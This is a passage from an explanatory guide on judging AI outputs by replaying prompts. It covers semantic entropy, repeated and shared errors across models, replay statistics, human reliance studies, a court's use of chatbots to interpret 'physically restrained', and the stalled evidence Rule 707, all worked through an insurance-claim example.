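This works for short answers, but two one-page summaries almost never match word for word. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

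semantic entropy = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Suppose seven of ten summaries recommend refusal because the house was empty, two recommend refusal because of an overdue premium, and one recommends payment. With natural logarithms, the entropy of these three groups is 0.80. If the reviewer groups the summaries by recommendation alone, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. Entropy would be 0 if all ten summaries meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different.

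Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They designed it to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. It wasn't designed to catch a wrong answer that a model repeats every time, because that answer isn't arbitrary.

### How well agreement detects errors

Researchers usually score an error detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

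*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, sampling five answers per question for the methods that need several. For two Qwen3 models, semantic entropy scored between about 52% and 64%, depending on the type of task. On question answering with the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 59%, while asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 77%. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similar 60% for semantic entropy on its own test. Five samples are few and the models are fairly small, but these scores are far too low to rely on semantic entropy alone.

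Agreement did better in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which asked a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model trivia questions. Checking an answer against three more samples gave an AUROC of 77% for one model and 79% for the other, but agreement was still the weakest of the signals compared.

Ding's study is the closest to what the reviewer is doing. It used 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question each time. A smaller check on Claude models used 48 questions with ten answers each. The table shows how often the majority answer was wrong on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, first overall and then only where at least 80% of the answers agreed.

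| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Every model's answers were more likely to be correct when its replays agreed, but for GPT-4.1 agreement lowered the chance of an error by only four percentage points. That model reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, so agreement did little to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level on 88% of the questions. In both families, the largest model was the most consistent but not the most accurate.

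GPQA questions are much harder than most insurance claims, and newer models have replaced all of these models, so the percentages don't apply to the insurer's system. They do show the need to test how well agreement predicts correctness for the specific model and task.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-zero answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, replays may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

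Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on inconsistent errors and 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree. Other methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. For instance, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations did worse in every comparison, though it stayed well above chance.

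Estimates of how many errors repeat depend on how strictly "repeat" is defined. In the trivia test, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred in all three extra samples. Ding's figures imply that about 70% of GPT-4.1's wrong majority answers on GPQA had at least 80% agreement. In *Humanity's First Exam*, consistent failures made up about half of the shortfall. A reviewer should therefore expect a substantial share of errors to recur when a request is replayed unchanged, though the exact share for insurance claims is unknown.

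Some apparent errors come from faults in the questions, the answer key or the grading software. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or wrongly marked. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models gave the same answer and were all marked wrong. Two of those answers were right but in a format the grading software didn't accept.

In long texts, one invented fact can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false statements in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false statements that followed an earlier one than for the first in a series, although the later ones were almost four times as common. In a one-page summary, invented facts that follow from an earlier mistake may therefore look more reliable than the mistake itself.

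### What a consistent answer is worth

Suppose the insurer has tested its system on old claims with known outcomes. On 80% of them the system is consistently right, on 10% it is consistently wrong, and on the other 10% its recommendations are mixed. A consistent recommendation is then right with probability

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) = 89%

If the mixed recommendations are right half the time, a single recommendation on a random claim is right 85% of the time. Learning that the recommendation is consistent raises that probability by only four points, while learning that it is mixed lowers it to 50%. Replays are therefore more useful for finding claims that need attention than for approving the rest.

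The 89% figure also applies only if the claim is typical. Householders are more likely to dispute a wrong refusal than a correct one, so the claims the reviewer sees probably include a higher share of consistent errors. If the system is consistently right on 60% of disputed claims and consistently wrong on 30%, a consistent recommendation on a disputed claim is right only 67% of the time. The insurer should test the system separately on disputed claims.

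### Whether new wording exposes repeated errors

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared three ways of asking a question again, using 16 models and six sets of tasks: repeating the prompt unchanged, paraphrasing it, and putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, one arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with the added sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

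On all six sets, paraphrasing the prompt detected errors slightly less well than repeating it. Adding a neutral sentence detected them better than either. On the arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 86% for repetition, 84% for paraphrasing and 92% for added context, but on questions about statistics it was 58%, 55% and 60%. The score for added context combines 30 ordinary answers with 30 given in new contexts, so some of the gain may come from having more answers. Wu and colleagues also found questions that models got wrong in every context.

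In Ding's data, too, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for everyone who tried them, even though the people collecting the answers wrote their own prompts. Changing the order of the options had more effect. In a test with 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Part of the agreement arose because the models tended to choose options in certain positions in the list. The reviewer can test for this by asking whether the insurer should "pay or refuse" in half of her replays and "refuse or pay" in the other half.

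Changing how the evidence looks between replays can also make agreement a better predictor of correctness. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) had three small vision models read charts, each drawn eight times in different styles from the same data, so the right answer could not change. Agreement across the eight drawings predicted correctness better than agreement across eight answers about one drawing, with an AUROC about 10 points higher. Most style changes had little or no detectable effect, but the software used to draw the chart had more than twice the effect of any other factor. A few changes that affect how the model reads the file are therefore more useful than many polite rephrasings of the prompt.

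Khanbayov and Kurban also worked out when agreement would prove an answer right. If the most common wrong answer never accounts for more than 1/L of the probability of being wrong, then any answer with a probability above 1/L must be right. For instance, if wrong answers always spread evenly over three alternatives, L is 3, and an answer the model gives more than a third of the time is right.

A choice between refusal and payment has only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and even complete agreement doesn't prove the answer is correct. An open question, such as how many days the house stood empty, has more possible wrong answers, so agreement on the number of days is better evidence than agreement on the recommendation. It still isn't proof, because a model can misread the same date in every replay.

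An insurer that trains its model to be more consistent could lose whatever evidence of correctness agreement across replays provides. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one of their models on its own majority answers, without telling it which were right. On chart types it had not seen in training, agreement rose in all five attempts, but the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 points.

### Asking a second model

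A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, both accept a given false statement 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7%.

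Choosing a second model from another company, as is commonly advised, made little difference in the experiments with 15 open-weight models. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activations, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but false agreement was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The two models' error rates mattered more than where the models came from, so the reviewer should give the second model's accuracy priority over its difference from the first.

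Other studies have found very different rates of shared errors between models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

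Much of the gap arises because the studies measured different things. The 9.6% includes questions that the second model got right, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong. The legal questions also had fixed options, and many models pick the same wrong option when it is tempting. A recommendation to pay or refuse is closer to the legal test.

Adding many models doesn't remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). This was about twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The genuine errors in *LLMs as a Jury* suggest a reason. On one chemistry question, all four models followed the same convention and gave the energy per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. Several models might likewise apply the usual meaning of "unoccupied"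 when the insurer's policy defines the word differently.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The reviewer asks the model separately whether "the policy covers this damage" and whether "the policy does not cover this damage". If the model labels both statements true, one of the labels must be wrong. If two models do this, they share an error. The check misses a consistently wrong recommendation, where the model confidently labels the true statement false and the false one true.

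### When disagreement comes from the question

Disagreement can also be misleading. Suppose the policy excludes damage in a house that has been "unoccupied" for 30 days, and the householder's son slept there every other weekend. If half of the replays recommend refusal and half recommend payment, the model may have read the file correctly, and the replays may differ because the policy doesn't specify whether occasional visits count.

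*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that sampling answers can't distinguish an unreliable model from a question with several valid readings. It proposes making small changes to the question that preserve its meaning, and treating low agreement across the answers as a sign of ambiguity. It avoids full paraphrases because they can accidentally settle the ambiguity. For example, if "unoccupied" becomes "with nobody living there", the visits no longer count as occupancy, and the replays may all recommend refusal.

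An unreliable model could also produce low agreement under this method. To check for this, the reviewer can add a sentence that defines the term, then replay the request with the opposite definition. If 20 replays with "occasional overnight stays count as occupation" all recommend payment and 20 with the opposite definition all recommend refusal, the model is reliable and the policy is unclear. A person at the insurer then has to decide what the policy means. If the recommendations stay mixed under both definitions, the problem is more likely to be the model.

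For some tasks, answers should vary across replays. Companies use language models to simulate survey respondents, and real people sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human data and found that the models often answered too consistently.

### How many replays are enough

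If n independent replays all give the same recommendation, the true rate q of other recommendations could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of q at which n matching results would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten matching replays give a limit of 26% on how often the system would recommend something else. Twenty give 14% and sixty give 5%. For larger numbers of matching replays, n, the limit is approximately 3/n. If one of twenty replays recommends payment instead, the limit rises from 14% to 22%. These limits don't measure how often the system is wrong.

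The replays also have to be independent. Sixty replays at temperature zero on a server that gives repeatable output all return the same result, so they count as only one observation. Sixty replays sent in one burst to a hosted service may share the same server conditions.

Khanbayov and Kurban point out that the majority share is also misleading in small samples because it is too high on average, since whichever answer comes up most often becomes the majority. If a model is equally likely to recommend refusal or payment, the majority share in eight replays will average 64%, although the true share is 50%. The share of matching pairs, which estimates the chance that two new replays would agree, doesn't have this bias. Ten replays with eight refusals and two payments form 45 pairs, of which 29 match, so the pairwise agreement is 64%.

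### Variation within and between wordings

Suppose the reviewer writes five versions of the request and runs each ten times. They lead to refusal at rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.8. She can divide the variation into two parts. For a single wording with refusal rate p, the variance of the recommendation is p(1 − p), so

within wordings = (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.136

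between wordings = (0.1² + 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² + 0.3²) / 5 = 0.024

The two add up to 0.16, the variance of all 50 recommendations. Most of the variation would therefore occur even if she never changed the wording.

The 0.024 is too high as an estimate of the wording's effect. Ten replays measure each rate only roughly, so the five rates would differ somewhat even if wording had no effect at all. To correct for this, she divides the squared differences by 4 instead of 5 and subtracts the expected sampling noise:

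0.12 / 4 − 0.136 / 9 = 0.030 − 0.015 = 0.015

The square root of 0.015 is about 0.12, so the refusal rates for different wordings typically differ from their average by about 12 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it uses only five wordings, and the fifth accounts for nearly all of the spread.

The fifth wording may stand out only by chance. If the ten recommendations to pay had been spread at random across the 50 replays, at least one of the five wordings would have received five or more of them about 9% of the time. The reviewer should run the fifth wording and one of the others again, perhaps 40 times each, and compare them using only the new replays.

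### Trying many variants and reporting one

The risk grows with the number of variants. Suppose the true refusal rate is 90% for every wording, and someone tries 20 wordings ten times each. The chance that at least one wording will lead to seven or fewer refusals is 77%. A householder's lawyer could present that wording as proof that the system is arbitrary. The insurer could present five wordings that all led to refusal and leave out the rest. Either conclusion could be wrong even if every reported replay is genuine.

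Striking examples of models' sensitivity to small prompt changes are easy to find even when the average effect is small. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making such changes, shows twelve questions on which a model went from a right answer to a wrong one after a change such as a typo or an extra space. Over all 1,172 questions, the four kinds of change lowered accuracy by only 0.34 to 2.30 points. The paper warns that the individual examples are illustrations, not evidence.

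Writing down the variants, the number of replays and the way of counting before the first run keeps the reviewer from choosing them afterwards. She then reports every variant on the list. If something unexpected turns up, she can add a variant later, but she should label it as an addition and test it on new replays. Ding states that two comparisons were chosen after earlier analyses and that their statistical tests are descriptive only.

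Even with a fixed list, running many tests makes a false positive more likely. *Compared to What?* (2026) ran twelve tests of whether changes to medical prompts affected the answers, and divided the usual 5% significance threshold by twelve. It compared each change with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt and with paraphrases. Some effects were larger than the variation between repeated runs but no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. If adding "the householder is elderly" changes the recommendation no more often than paraphrasing does, the reviewer has no evidence that age in particular matters.

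If ten replays show no difference between two prompt wordings, that may only mean that ten were too few. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore require anyone who claims that two sets of answers are equivalent to say in advance how large a difference they would ignore.

### Reviewing the insurance claim

For the claim with the burst pipe, the reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question, which is whether the refusal is right and whether the empty house explains it. Decide what counts as the same answer, for instance the same recommendation on the same ground.
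2. List the variants and what each should do. Five should change nothing: two paraphrases, a neutral opening sentence, "refuse or pay" in place of "pay or refuse", and the plumber's report before the policy. One should reverse the recommendation: a file in which the house stood empty for 12 days.
3. Set the number of replays and the largest difference in refusal rates that she would ignore.
4. Run the unchanged request 60 times over several days, and read any summary that the software can't classify.
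5. Run each harmless variant ten times and the 12-day version 20 times, alternating them with unchanged replays in case the provider updates the model.
6. If the recommendations are mixed, define any unclear term in each direction and run the request again. For an agent, use placebo replays before blaming a particular step.
7. Give the file to an accurate second model, without the first model's recommendation.
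8. Check the decisive facts against the documents and the policy, whatever the replays show.
9. Record every result, including variants that had no effect.

This takes about 130 replays before any on the second model, so it suits disputed claims more than routine ones. For routine claims, the insurer could run three replays and send any disagreement to a person. Ding found that stopping once the answers agreed took 60% fewer samples than always taking 50, with the same error rate. Agreement is therefore a reasonable guide to where to spend effort, provided someone also checks a random sample of claims where all the replays agree.

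Suppose the model recommends refusal in all 60 unchanged replays, in 48 of the 50 with harmless changes, and in only 1 of the 20 with a 12-day vacancy. The recommendation is stable and clearly depends on the length of the vacancy. The second model also recommends refusal.

The reviewer then reads the plumber's report. The plumber came 41 days after the householder left, but the report describes the damage as about two weeks old. The pipe therefore burst when the house had been empty for about 27 days, and the exclusion begins at 30. Every replay had counted the days to the plumber's visit instead of to the burst.

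## How people review with repeated and varied outputs

The reviewer couldn't have caught the mistake about the burst pipe by comparing summaries, because every summary contained it. When summaries differ, she has to decide what the differences mean. Few people have practice at this, since most chatbots show one answer at a time.

### Two or three answers instead of one

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, first looked at how repeated answers differ. They asked ChatGPT 20 questions that invite common misconceptions, then repeated each question, reworded it or followed up with "Is it a correct answer?" Most often, the two answers differed only in wording. Other pairs had the same main answer with different or fuller details, and some had different main answers.

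In the main experiment, 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany, with supporting details to match. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's abilities.

People who read conflicting passages rated the AI lower but scored higher on comprehension. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for more accurate models, two passages improved comprehension more, while three made it worse.

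However, a high comprehension score doesn't mean that a reader can tell which passage is right. One of the three questions asked about a detail that was the same in every passage, so readers could answer it just by reading carefully. Someone who reads one passage for each country learns that at least one is wrong, but only about 20% of people in a pilot knew or could guess the correct country. The experiment also used a single topic and 14 combinations of passages, with an average of 18 people each. The experiment is weak evidence that two is the best number of outputs to show a claims reviewer.

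The benefit also depends on how often the outputs conflict. If each passage were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, two passages would conflict 18% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time. Since models often repeat their errors, both passages would be wrong more often in practice, and readers who saw two wrong passages would get no warning.

### More accurate or only more doubtful

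In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. Participants accepted nine of ChatGPT's 13 wrong first answers. They then retried the questions with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong".

People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. If the insurer's staff react the same way, 20 matching summaries could make them more certain of a mistake.

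Differences between answers could prompt people to check further. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two dates for Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. This part of the study had only 16 participants, so it can suggest how people behave but not how common each behavior is.

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which participants didn't know. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources or both. The last column of the table averages the results for correct and wrong answers.

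| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participant right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they hadn't, though those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway.

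Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One response said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself, 16.7% if it was consistent, and about 27% if there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore did little more than offset the harm from the explanations, and participants still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

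This result doesn't show whether contradictions helped people judge answers more accurately or just made them more doubtful. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected Theta's wrong answer was automatically right. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways, and each was within a single response rather than between replays.

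The overall scores don't estimate how often reviewers make mistakes at work, because Kim and colleagues made half of the answers wrong and chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants in the main study also couldn't search the internet themselves, whereas the insurance reviewer has the whole file.

### Tools for comparing many outputs

Gero (2024) tested five ways of displaying a large number of outputs from one prompt in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*. One was a plain grid. The others used text analysis to find unique words, exact matches, or passages with similar wording and position. Some highlighted these in a grid, while others interleaved the outputs and greyed out the repeated text.

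Other tools organise outputs by meaning, including two that *Evalet* (2025) describes. Luminate has a model generate outputs that vary along chosen dimensions and displays them along those dimensions. Policy Projector arranges requests and responses on a map, so that a user can find groups of similar ones and write rules for them. *Evalet* itself breaks each output into fragments, labels what each fragment does with respect to a chosen criterion, and displays the labels from many outputs together. If the criterion were how well a summary justifies its recommendation, the reviewer could find every fragment that cites an exclusion without reading 60 full pages.

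These tools make differences easier to find, but they can hide an error that all the outputs share. The insurance summaries all said 41 days, so a display that greys out repeated text would have greyed out that figure. For this kind of review, a more useful display would show the figure beside the passage it came from in the plumber's report, so that the reviewer could check it even when the summaries agree.

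### A judge asks the same question thirty times

The best-known use of replays in a court opinion is in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). While robbing a convenience store, Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a cashier across the counter for about a minute. Nothing in the record indicated that he touched the cashier. US sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the appeals court had to decide whether Deleon had done so.

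The court upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required it to. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed but wrote separately to argue that those decisions had misread the phrase "physically restrained". As far as Newsom knew, no reputable dictionary defined the phrase as a whole, so he asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning, then asked Claude. When he asked Claude again, the answer was slightly different, which worried him.

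Newsom had asked the second time in the same chat, so the prompt included the first question and answer. He noted that this could have affected the result, so he put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, using a new chat every time. A law clerk also ran the question once on an OpenAI model at temperature zero.

The 30 answers varied in length, structure and examples, but Newsom concluded that they shared a "common core": physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. On that reading, pointing a gun at someone does not count as physical restraint.

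He argued that the variation was not a worry because chatbots' default settings are designed to introduce some, and a survey of ordinary people would also produce answers with the same meaning in different words. He came to see the small differences as a sign that the models reflected everyday speech.

The comparison with a survey is weak. A vendor could make the answers vary more by raising the temperature, even if Americans' use of the phrase hadn't changed. Thirty answers from three models also represent far fewer independent opinions than answers from 30 people. And even if all ten answers from each model match, the model could still give a different answer fairly often.

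Whether a difference is small also depends on the case. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint. Blocking requires neither contact nor a device, so this example could matter in a robbery where the gunman stood in the only doorway. None of the 20 answers from ChatGPT and Claude mentions a gun or a threat. The temperature-zero answer comes closest to addressing the dispute, because it excludes "verbal commands or psychological tactics", but only one of those 20 answers, from Claude, draws a similar contrast.

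Newsom asked the models for a definition and applied it to the robbery himself. He acknowledged that other researchers ask models to decide the case directly. He called his test "not perfectly scientific" and proposed using models to supplement dictionaries. The models added little in this case, because Judge Robin Rosenbaum had reached the same reading from dictionary definitions of the two words. The opinion is a useful, detailed record of how one judge interpreted repeated outputs, but it can't show how often the method gives a correct reading.

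*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind Newsom's approach: that the phrase has one correct meaning and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Most critics challenge the second assumption, but the first matters just as much in a dispute over whether weekend visits make a house "occupied". If ordinary speakers disagree about that, 30 matching answers would hide the disagreement.

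*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also mentions a more specific use. In an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeals court tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a model whether a dog would be harmed if its owner left it in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat.

### When the form of the question changes the verdict

Newsom repeated his question but never reworded it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested rewording with 138 invented insurance disputes. They gave 15 models a policy term and a loss, then asked in nine ways whether an ordinary speaker would consider the loss covered. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the loss was not covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right.

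In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model answered both "covered" and "not covered" across the nine forms of the question. Coin tosses would give about the same result, but the models were not answering at random. One cause was a bias towards certain answers. A model that always answers "yes" will say a loss is covered under one form of the question and not covered under another.

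The smallest instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 shows this pattern. Its answers split five forms to four in 129 of the 138 disputes, exactly the split a model would produce by always answering "yes" and always choosing option A. The plain yes-or-no question alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model answered that the loss was covered in all 138 disputes.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the total suggests. It gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine forms of the question in 68 disputes, and on seven in another 57. Some forms were confusing, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, which Purushothama and colleagues admit is hard even for people. Four of the forms produced about two thirds of the minority verdicts, but the other five still produced a unanimous verdict in only 33% of cases.

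The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4's answers to the plain yes-or-no question came closest to the human judgments. With the best cut-off for turning its probabilities into verdicts, these answers matched the human majority in 83% of disputes. Always saying that the loss was covered would have matched it in 61%.

In one of the disputes, a sculptor filled a bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint damaged the walls. Her policy covered a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's outputs strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

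These results don't directly contradict Newsom's, because the researchers asked for verdicts on specific facts, while he asked for a definition. They also used the probabilities of the first word of each answer, so the models couldn't reason before answering. Most of the models were small, all are now old, and current ones may handle negation much better. Still, the study shows that stable answers to one wording are not enough to establish ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords the question until it gets the answer it wants. A court could reduce that risk by having both sides agree on the wordings before anyone runs them.

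### The proposed US rule on AI evidence

Newsom ran the models himself, and neither side offered the models' answers as evidence. If a party offers AI output at trial, a judge may need to decide whether it is reliable enough to admit. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets standards for expert testimony, including testimony from an expert who relied on AI. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party presents the output without an expert, for instance through an employee who only typed in the question.

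Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May 2026. It would apply to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and the party offering the output would have to show that it:

- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

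The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

No version of the rule is in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments on the first draft, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), and many commenters considered the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A conference with experts was planned for October 15, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still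 Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

The draft is still a useful guide to what a court might ask about replays. According to an accompanying note, judges should consider what records a system keeps and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". They should also consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to it. An insurer with recorded seeds and a batch-invariant server could reproduce its summary exactly, but it would still need separate evidence that the system's recommendations are usually right.

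The note also suggests that the other side might challenge AI output by showing "prior inconsistencies or specific contradiction". Suppose the householder sues and the insurer offers the summary as evidence. If an earlier run on the same file had recommended payment, that would be an inconsistency. With 60 matching refusals, the householder's lawyer would have little inconsistency to cite. The plumber's report would be much stronger evidence, because it contradicts the summary's reason for refusal.
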